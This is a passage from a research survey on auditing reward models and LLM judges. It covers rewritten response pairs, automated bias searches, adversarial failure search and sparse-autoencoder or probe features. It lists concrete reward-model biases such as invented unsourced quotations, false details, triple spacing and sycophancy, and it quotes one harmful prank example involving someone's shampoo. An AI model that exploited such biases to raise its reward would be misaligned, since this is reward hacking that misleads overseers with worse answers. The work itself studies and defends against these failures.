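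Adding the invitation to the worse response raised its score by 2.5, but the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about the moon. Another edit, meant to make a response answer directly before giving context, put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front of a muddled answer. This raised the score by 2.7, but it also made the answer more correct. Two language models rated edits like these above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should. The study by He and colleagues used single rewrites, without the correction that Reber and colleagues used.

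The 92 percent figure shows that the mechanisms describe the winners accurately, but it doesn't show that the features they name affected the scores. The explainer was given the winning response before it wrote the mechanism. The judge, a language model standing in for a human reader, then received only the mechanism and the two responses, and chose the response that fitted the mechanism better. If the winner has bullet points and the loser doesn't, "uses bullet points" leads the judge to the right answer even if the bullet points had no effect on the score.

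### Six biases in one reward model

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. They took 50 pairs and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human raters on that pair. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining mechanisms into six biases. The researchers illustrated each one by editing the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

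| Bias | Edit |
|---|---|
| Padding | Adds a second sentence that repeats the first in other words |
| Polished style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Mirroring the user | Opens by repeating the figures from the question |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertiveness | Changes "can" to "should" |
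| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Each of these biases is specific enough to test. An overseer can ask a language model to change "can" to "should" in a thousand answers and compare the scores, whereas "confidence" doesn't specify what to edit. The last two biases conflict, since one rewards sounding sure and the other rewards stating doubt precisely. Nadaf found something similar in another model, where the directions for confidence and hedging both pointed towards higher reward.

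The list rests on the pairs, out of 50, where the model and the raters disagreed, so it can't show how common each bias is. To check whether the list was useful, the researchers had GPT-4o add features the model favored, such as extra polish or padding, to responses that raters had rejected, and then trained the reward model further on the altered pairs. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn reward without improving the answer, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2 percent. The targeted pairs beat ordinary data by 3.1 points for FsfairX, but by only 0.4 for the small Skywork model. The biases seem to be real in at least two of the three models, but much of the improvement came from training on more data of any kind.

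### How such a pair differs from a robot's example

When rewriting one attribute of a response flips a reward model's choice between two responses, the overseer sees that this attribute outweighed every other difference between them. A contested merge is revealing in a similar way, because a self-driving car must trade closeness to other vehicles against delay with little else going on, so a passenger can see which the car weighs more heavily.

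Huang and colleagues picked each scene for how much it would add to a passenger's beliefs about all the car's reward weights, whereas a rewritten pair explains one comparison that somebody already had. The rewriting method has no model of what the reader believes, so it can't distinguish a pair that corrects a mistaken guess from one that confirms the obvious.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to choosing examples for a reader. They ranked the fifteen attributes by how much each mattered to a reward model overall, then looked for the comparison where the ranking was most similar. That is how they found the dog-fight example. This method finds a typical case, which may not be informative. If an overseer already expects a reward model to penalize harmful content, they learn nothing from the most typical example of this behavior, and the second most typical example would probably repeat the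 first.

Counterfactual pairs can also show behaviour over time. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert pair a car that drives straight and earns +4 with a version that swerves and earns +2. They choose pairs by six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity between the two trajectories, and variety compared with the pairs already shown. They tried 30 ways of weighting the criteria and kept the one that taught a learner best. This use of a learner resembles the learner model in the driving study.

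Their experiments used a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network learned from 800 pairs, using 46 hand-made features. Its reward predictions on new pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values. It learned much less from randomly generated pairs, and the most important criterion was the size of the reward difference. No person took part, and few people would read 800 pairs. The variety criterion was based only on a pair's length, its starting time and whether the alternative did better or worse, so two pairs that differed in these respects would count as varied even if both were about swerving.

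A collection of single-attribute pairs also doesn't show how a reward model trades one attribute off against another. He et al. merged the mechanisms from 100 pairs into fifteen general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B. One is for plain, direct answers with little commentary, and another is for answers that go beyond the question with background and wider implications. Both can be true, since each may prevail on different prompts, but an overseer who reads the list can't predict which response the model will prefer when they conflict. In the driving example, the merge and the slow car together bounded the trade-off from both sides. An auditor could do the same for text with a pair in which one response is more direct and the other gives more background, followed by pairs that vary the amount of each.

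Rewriting also starts from prompts that somebody has already collected. If a reward model has an odd preference that appears only on unusual prompts, editing common prompts will not reveal it, and finding it requires searching over many prompts.

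## Can a language model find the revealing examples?

To find an odd preference by rewriting, someone has to guess both the attribute and the kind of prompt on which it matters. They can start from known biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists length, formatting, flattery and made-up details. For language models that act as judges, *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adds answer position, the judge's own writing and gender.

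Even a familiar bias can be hard to measure. Wang and colleagues tested how seven formatting habits affect scores from Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model. The table shows the average change in score for each habit on 512 varied prompts and on 64 requests for how-to guides.

| Habit | Varied prompts | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
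| Opening such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

An overseer who tested lists only on varied prompts would conclude that they make no difference.

A preference alone is not a fault, though, since a how-to guide may well be better with a list. Wang and colleagues therefore call a feature A a bias only if the reward model favours it and a separate judge of quality does not. Using rewritten pairs that differ in A, they compute two numbers:

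$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(\text{with } A) - r(\text{without } A)\big]$$

$$J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with } A$$

Ties count as half. The feature is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model used in place of human judges.

### Propose, test, select, vary

The search for such features uses language models at almost every step:

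1. **Prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, political opinions and conspiracy theories. A language model invented situations for each topic, and another wrote the prompts a user might send.
2. **Proposals.** Six open language models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork scored the answers. A language model then read several scored answers to one prompt and listed features that seemed to go with the scores. Its instructions did not mention reward models or biases, so that it would not simply recite known ones. The researchers also reversed the scores and asked for features of the low-scoring answers, to steer it towards features that people might dislike.
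3. **Pairs.** Another language model added each proposed feature to existing answers. Its prompt asked for minimal changes and told it to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the feature required a change. Skywork scored both versions, and Claude chose the better one.
4. **Selection.** The algorithm dropped the weakest candidates and kept those nearest the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no rival beats on both measures. A candidate with a reward gain of 0.9 and a judge win rate of 20 percent loses to one with 1.0 and 10 percent.
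5. **Variation.** A language model wrote four variations of each survivor, and the loop returned to step 3. The search started from 64 candidates, kept 16 in each of the middle rounds and ended with 10.
6. **Confirmation.** The researchers tested the finalists on held-out prompts, with rewriters from three companies and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. They removed duplicates and harmless features by hand, then ran the rest on a new test set.

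### What the search found

Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached the test set, and ten of them passed for both the reward model and the judge. The figures below are averages over the three rewriters. The last column shows the share of the sampled answers that already had the feature.

| Topic | Feature | Reward gain | Judge win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | +1.21 | 13% | 1.6% |
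| The model's consciousness | Explains terms in brackets | +1.72 | 34% | 5.5% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | +0.79 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Politics | Opens by claiming to be objective | +1.27 | 39% | 0.4% |
| Politics | Puts three spaces between words | +1.16 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 22% | 33.1% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional | +2.82 | 21% | 6.0% |
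| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | +1.21 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Unethical requests | Lists steps for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 20% | 0.0% |
| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.19 | 34% | 5.5% |

The spacing result surprised the researchers most. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the proposer suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature, which lowered the score by 0.40 on the first batch. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91, and the final version was triple spaces. The two early versions survived because the algorithm discards only a fixed share of the candidates, those with the lowest reward gains, so a feature that lowers the score can stay in the pool long enough to lead to one that raises it.

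When the researchers tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect was clearly positive in eleven and clearly negative in seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. Skywork therefore rewards extra spaces on political questions, but not in general.

In one example of the unsourced quotations, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll, and the original answer is that the model can't provide such information. The rewrite adds that the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false." The search had found only the preference for unsourced quotations, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favoured invented details in general, and they wrote this broader feature by hand. Adding plausible but false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, and Claude preferred the result only 16 percent of the time.

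The confirmation step is more careful than most, but it checks the reward model and the judge separately. Each must show a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters, and they don't have to be the same two. For "encourages gathering evidence", the reward gains were 1.73, 2.08 and −0.17, and the judge's win rates were 32, 55 and 11 percent, so the reward model and the judge disagreed only on the first rewriter's pairs. They also disagreed on only one rewriter's pairs for "describes mistakes that get people caught", which leaves eight results that hold up with two or more rewriters.

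### Does refining the guesses help?

Generating hundreds of guesses at once and keeping the best would be simpler than refining them over several rounds. The paper calls this flat search "best-of-N", but N here is the number of guesses about the reward model, not the number of responses sampled as in the usual best-of-n. To compare flat search with refinement, the researchers generated 320 guesses in total, whether over five rounds, three rounds or one.

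They compared the confirmed biases with a score that rewards strength and variety:

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\, \text{similarity}(A_i, A_j)\Big)$$

The sum runs from the strongest bias to the weakest, and similarity is measured between the descriptions of the two biases. Two biases with gains of 2.0 and 1.5 score 3.2 together if their similarity is 0.2, but only 2.15 if it is 0.9. Five rounds did best, then three, then one. The researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any confirmed biases, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions. The history of the spacing bias plausibly explains the ranking, since a flat search would have had to guess that bias outright.

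The researchers also tested whether the search misses biases by injecting some. They used one ordinary reward model as both the reward model and the judge. When a response had a chosen feature, they added a constant to its score in the first role and subtracted it in the second. Random noise stood in for everything else that affects scores. The three features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers and lists.

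The proposer often named the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the signal. Wang and colleagues point out that it may not be relying strictly on the difference between high- and low-scoring answers. If it suggests headers and lists whatever the scores, its success is little evidence that it can find unfamiliar biases. The test also covered only the proposal step, with ten trials per condition, so five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76 percent.

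How common the feature was in the sampled answers mattered more. The proposer did best when some answers had the feature and others didn't, and it struggled when nearly all or almost none had it. It can only suggest features it sees in those answers, and the search reaches others mainly through variation over several rounds.

### Searching for failures instead of descriptions

Pathmanathan and Huang's method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* looks for individual responses and doesn't try to name the attribute. A revealing example is either a clearly good response that the reward model scores below a bad response to the same prompt, or a clearly bad response that it scores above a good one.

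To find a good response with a low score, the method uses a language model trained to write responses that raters like. At each position, it picks one of that model's five most likely next tokens, aiming to keep the reward low while also accounting for fluency. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. The language model keeps the search from producing gibberish.

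The results are only partly interpretable. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. A rambling refusal full of misspellings scored −3.56, while an answer suggesting dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules, which might cause an allergic reaction, scored 0.73. This is a real failure, but the low score could come from the refusal, the rambling or the misspellings. The paper acknowledges that it finds failures but not the reasons for them.

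Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, confirm the examples by rating whether the new response is about as harmful as the one it replaces, but they do not check whether it is as good in other ways. By this measure, the method found more good responses with low scores than Jiang and colleagues' attribute list did, and about as many bad responses with high scores.

The stronger evidence comes from retraining on the failures. The researchers added about 4,250 corrected pairs to a training set of 42,537 and retrained the reward model. According to the published abstract of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, robustness to distortions such as padding and misspelling improved by 35 to 45 percent on average. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. This method gives an overseer a better reward model,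 but the overseer still has to work out what was wrong with the old one.

### Starting from a judge's mistakes

Lai and colleagues study language model judges, which compare two answers and explain their choice. Their method, BiasScope, uses these explanations as clues to a judge's biases. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to include one of seven known biases. When the judge wrongly prefers a rewritten answer, it has to explain its mistake and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads both explanations and names the biases they suggest.

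To test a candidate bias, the teacher writes it into the wrong answers of JudgeBench, a benchmark of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the list, and the next round starts from the longer list. After at most four rounds, each of the seven judges had between 14 and 48 confirmed biases, which raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. One is a preference for new or unusual information.

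Using correct answers is an advantage because whether an answer is wrong doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. The rewriting occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one, but on a sample this raised the share of matching answers only from 6.6 to 8.5 percent. However, the threshold is weak. Any increase counts, so a rewrite with no systematic effect would pass about half the time. The researchers also measured the increase on the same pairs they had used to select the biases, which exaggerates it.

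The rewrites were also longer than the originals, which makes their effect harder to interpret. On another benchmark, they raised the error rate of a judge built on Llama from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, but only to 27.9 percent when cut back to the original length. For a Mistral judge, the error rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 percent with the full rewrites and to 36.1 percent with the shortened ones. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as evidence that the biases matter beyond length. But shortening the rewrites eliminated about nine-tenths of the effect, either because length caused it or because the cuts removed the added material.

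Some of the biases carry over to stronger models. The researchers wrote ten biases they had found in a judge with 1.5 billion parameters into the JudgeBench answers, then kept 1,178 pairs that a larger model had misjudged and that passed a human check. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7 percent of these pairs, and four of five strong judges did no better than guessing. The fifth was wrong only 20.4 percent of the time. Selecting pairs that one model had already misjudged makes the test harder than everyday judging, but it doesn't explain why most of the others failed too.

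### Rules that a computer can run

People can disagree about which texts fit a description such as "overly formal." *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead requires a language model to write each guess as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then counts how often each rule holds for each label, and keeps the rules that predict a label on two separate parts of the data. A revealing example is a text for which one of these rules holds.

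For text classifiers, the researchers add a second test. A language model edits the texts so that the rule no longer holds, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. They ran this test on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One classifier relied on nine of the ten rules that had passed the statistical test, and another on only six.

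In a control test on film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predicted whether a review was positive, but removing them didn't significantly change model predictions. None of the five testable rules on one dataset or the eight on the other passed this test. A rule can therefore hold in the data without a model depending on it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the statistical part to the preference pairs in RewardBench 2, separately for each kind of prompt. Length and formatting were the main patterns in one subset, and markdown headers were the main pattern in another. Among the safety prompts, apologetic refusals multiplied the odds of a label by 161 and predicted it perfectly. Among prompts about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed the test. This result doesn't show whether the subset has no such patterns or only ones that can't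 be written in a line of code.

This last application had no reward model to edit against, so these rules describe the benchmark. A safety prompt may call for a refusal, and then the pattern isn't a shortcut.

### When the judge is wrong too

The search by Wang and colleagues finds only biases that Claude doesn't share. If Claude also favored unsourced quotations, the win rate would be above 50 percent and the algorithm would drop the candidate. The manual check couldn't recover it, because the researchers only looked at candidates that had passed the judge. Shared biases are probably common, since reward models and judges both learn from human text and human ratings. The results from Lai and colleagues also show how easily judges go wrong.

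The opposite mistake is possible too. Claude disliked the suggestion that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, perhaps because it sounds condescending after a bare refusal, but some people would welcome it. Wang and colleagues print random pairs so that readers can see that the biased versions are worse, and they expect the choice of judge not to matter much, but they didn't have people rate the pairs. A second judge from another company would be an easy check, and verified answers would be a better one for factual prompts.

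The search will mostly miss biases towards longer answers or a different structure, because the rewriter must preserve length, tone and style, and the proposer is told to avoid features that need large changes.

### Biases that training may never reach

None of the sampled answers had triple spaces between words, so training may never reinforce this spacing. The formula for the ideal policy gives a rough idea of how much each bias matters, assuming that a feature adds the same amount to every answer's reward.

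With β at 1, the 1.16 points for triple spaces multiply the odds by about 3, so a policy that uses them once in a million answers would use them about three times in a million. Suggestions to see a mental health professional start at 6 percent and gain 2.82 points, so they would rise to about 52 percent. Praise for vigilance has the smallest gain in the table, but it starts at 33 percent and would reach about 46 percent.

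These figures come from the answers of six other language models, so a developer would need to count the features in the actual policy's output. Wang and colleagues say that the biases they found may never reach a language model, but that they are still worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones will. That is reasonable for a developer who plans to reuse the reward model, since a different starting policy may write the rare feature more often, but it is a weaker reason to show triple spaces to an overseer who has time for ten examples and wants to know what one policy will do.

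### Disagreement and separation

The search for biases picks features on which the reward model and the judge disagree, whatever the overseer already believes. A strong preference for flattery would easily meet this criterion, but an overseer who expected it would learn nothing from it. The robot's algorithm would choose differently, because it selects examples by how much a learner gains from them.

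The spacing bias shows the difference more clearly. Suppose an overseer sees Skywork prefer a triple-spaced answer about politics. Three explanations fit this example and are equally likely: extra spaces raise the score everywhere, they raise it only in some conversational topics, or anything that makes a text look longer raises it. The overseer then sees the triple-spaced version of a workplace email lose. If each explanation predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, the probability of the second explanation rises from 33 to 82 percent.

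The robot's rule would choose the email, but the search for biases would skip it because the judge also prefers normal spacing there. An overseer who sees only disagreements could make the same mistake as the passengers who saw one-sided examples.

The disagreement rule has the advantage when the overseer's list of explanations is missing the right one, and nobody would have listed triple spaces.

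## What do a reward model's internal features show that examples do not?

When a reward model prefers a triple-spaced answer about politics, an overseer with access to the model's weights can look for the reason in its internal activations. These activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers search them for directions that match concepts a person would recognise. If they find one, they can remove that direction or measure how much it adds to a response's score.

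### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe starts from a property that somebody has already named. Researchers collect texts with the property and texts without it, record the reward model's internal state h for each, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Fein and colleagues subtract one group's average state from the other's and scale the result to length 1:

$$p = \text{normalize}\big(\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

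For uncertainty, the texts with the property begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the others give the same answer directly. The number $p^\top h$ then measures how much of the property a new response has. To remove it, the researchers subtract that component from the state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component. If the reward is $w^\top h$, the score falls by $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. For example, if a response has a component of 5 along the direction and $w^\top p$ is 0.3, its score drops by 1.5. A response without the property keeps its score, and if $w^\top p$ is 0, every response does. Subtracting $(w^\top p)\,p$ from the weights $w$ has the same effect, so a developer can make the correction once, in the last layer.

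A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each internal state x as a sum of a few of them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and b is a constant shift. Training adjusts all of these to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to x as possible. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength of the active features.

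Unlike the scores alone, sparsity gives a reason to prefer one description of a state over another. Suppose a state has two entries and the dictionary's directions are the first axis, the second axis and the diagonal between them. The state (3, 3) can be described as 3 units of each axis or as about 4.2 units of the diagonal. If K is 1, so that one direction must describe the state, only the diagonal reconstructs it. When many texts produce states like this, training will keep the diagonal as a feature.

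Researchers hope that people can name the directions that allow such short descriptions. The training objective doesn't require this, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

### A reward that is a sum of features

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model called SARM around a sparse autoencoder. They started from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained the autoencoder on the internal states at the middle layer, using 50 million sequences of general web text. They used only the state at the end of each sentence, hoping for features that describe meaning instead of single words. Then they cut off the layers above, froze the encoder and attached one weight to each feature. They trained these weights and the layers below on a set of 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is

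$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

In the larger version, the state has 4,096 entries and the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score gap between two responses to the same prompt is the sum of $w_i(z_i^A - z_i^B)$ over the features active in either response.

The constraint doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. The other models' scores came from a public leaderboard, and the models also differ in size and training. In a more controlled comparison, replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

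Zhang and colleagues named the features by running SARM on a separate preference dataset, collecting the sentences that activated each feature, and asking GPT-4o to describe what those sentences had in common. The table shows five of the descriptions.

| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A chemistry solution ending in a boxed answer |
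| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | A comparison of two science books |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to help with any other questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about sausages |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | A warning to be careful not to get caught |

The weights have the signs most people would want. But an overseer could not tell from the weights alone which feature matters most, because a feature's contribution is its weight times its strength, and many features are rarely active.

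Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could use a feature to control the reward model's scores. They multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly linked to safe responses by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Those other scores include rejected responses to safety prompts and responses to every other kind of prompt, so a rise in the rejected safety responses could be hard to see. The researchers don't report whether the edited model ranked more pairs correctly.

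### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

SARM makes a new reward model interpretable, but an overseer usually has to examine an existing one. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) attached a sparse autoencoder to reward models after training them. They trained two small reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on hidden states three-quarters of the way through the network.

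Nobody wants to read 16,384 features, so the method ranks them by how differently they behave on the two sides of a preference pair:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the total activation of feature i over all the chosen responses, $h_i^-$ is the same for the rejected ones, and C is the average total across features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's activation totals 300 on chosen responses and 900 on rejected ones, and C is 300, its score is −600/1,500, or −0.4. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

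To test these features, they scored every preference pair in the training data by how much more the chosen response activated the safe features than the rejected response did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones. Then they reversed the labels of the 5 percent of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of the original RewardBench.

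| Which 5 percent of labels the researchers reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs ranked by GPT-4o mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Pairs ranked by the original model's reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs ranked by the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

This is the best evidence here that internal features show something reading the examples does not. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, read the pairs and failed to find the ones that taught the reward model about safety. The features identified them, and reversing those pairs' labels did not harm the reward model's judgement of ordinary chat.

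The opposite experiment gave a weaker result. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent, while removing a random 4 percent raised it to 93.0. The gain is small, since random changes to the data alone move accuracy by about a point.

Reversing labels tests the 32 features together, so it doesn't confirm that any one of them is named correctly. To test a single feature, described as refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, Shi and colleagues multiplied its activation by five and rescored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen responses gained an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one safety pair they examined in detail, the chosen response rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected one didn't change. The experiment is small, and they call it preliminary, but it shows that the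 feature affects scores mainly in safety pairs, as expected from its description.

### Do the directions have to be the right ones?

A third method gives reason to doubt how special such features are. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders already published by other researchers for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and did not fine-tune the language model. For each task, it selected the 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. It then measured how far each response's internal state lies along the directions of these 256 features and trained a small network to turn the 256 numbers into a score, using about 1,000 preference pairs.

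They then tried other inputs to the small network, with the following accuracies for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

| Input | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| The selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones in accuracy. Information about which response people prefer therefore seems to be spread widely through the state, and a set of directions can predict preferences well even if the preferences don't depend on it. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

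SparseRM did have a slight advantage when it filtered training data for a policy. The policy trained on its selections reached 79.9 percent on the safety test, against 78.7 percent for the version that used the whole state. The gain was under one point on the other tests. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the selected directions changing less between the training pairs and the policy's own text. They reported the best of five rounds of training for each method.

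SparseRM also loses much of what makes features readable. It measures the state along every selected direction, so all 256 numbers are usually nonzero, and its scoring network can combine them in ways that don't split into a sum of separate contributions. It is therefore more useful for scoring responses with little compute than for explaining how a reward model scores them.

### Which biases follow a single direction?

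Probes allow a stricter test of a named direction, since removing the direction should remove the bias and change nothing else. Fein and colleagues ran this test on five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and one from OpenAssistant based on an older language model called DeBERTa. To find a length direction, they compared the long and the concise correct solutions from their maths test. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above a wrong one, before and after they removed that direction.

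| Reward model | Concise and correct: before | After | Long and correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised long solutions, and three of them recovered most of the gap. The DeBERTa model got worse at picking long correct answers, as it should have. It could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of similar length, so its 83.7 percent score came from favouring longer answers.

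The models' response to expressed uncertainty followed a single direction more closely. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models still tended to prefer the direct version on questions they got right, but they now preferred the hesitant version on most questions they got wrong.

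The correction for answer order worked less consistently across models. In multiple-choice maths questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy depended heavily on the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Removing the position directions cut this to 4.3 points. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before the removal and 7.7 after.

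Combining the corrections barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But in one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If a developer kept the same penalty β for moving away from the starting policy, the training signal would be about a quarter as strong. An overseer who checked only benchmark accuracy would miss this.

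A direction can also carry real information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one. Partial removal, with α at 0.5, didn't lower it in any model.

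The method did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models sided with it 24 to 63 percent of the time on questions they had got right without a suggestion. The researchers then built a direction from answers that agree with the user and answers that don't, and removed it. On one set of questions, this reduced how often the Qwen-based 8B model accepted wrong suggestions from 37 to 16 percent, but it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57 to 17 percent. On maths questions, the Allen Institute's model's acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 percent, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96 to 28 percent.

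This outcome isn't very surprising, because a direction for agreement includes both good and bad agreement. A probe built only from cases where the user is wrong might do better. The result shows that this direction fails, but it is weaker evidence that every direction would.

The other resistant bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. To measure it, Fein and colleagues compared each response's probability under one language model with its probability under a panel of others, then correlated the difference with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual models. They argue that a single direction could not correct this, because a model's style is tied to the content of its answers and varies with the prompt.

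### Choosing the correction for each dataset

A correction that helps on one kind of text may not help on another. For their length test on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths questions. Liu and colleagues automate part of the choice of correction with BiasReducer, which selects from a set of stored corrections for each new dataset.

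Their method uses an encoder like a sparse autoencoder's, but reserves one feature for each attribute on a list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. The encoder is trained on differences between the internal states for preferred and rejected responses. The length feature must track natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a language model rewrites a text to be longer or shorter. A separate term captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, to keep the side effects of rewriting out of the named features.

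For each attribute a, the method finds the direction $C_a$ in which the internal state varies with that feature, and edits the last layer's weights:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

Setting λ to 1 removes the direction completely, as the projection does. Liu and colleagues instead pick the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

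For a new dataset, the method ranks each attribute twice, by how strongly the scores vary with it and by how much editing it would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and starts with the attribute that has the lowest total. If length ranks first and second, and confidence ranks third and first, their totals are 3 and 4, so the method starts with length. This step uses only the responses and their scores, so nobody has to say which response is better.

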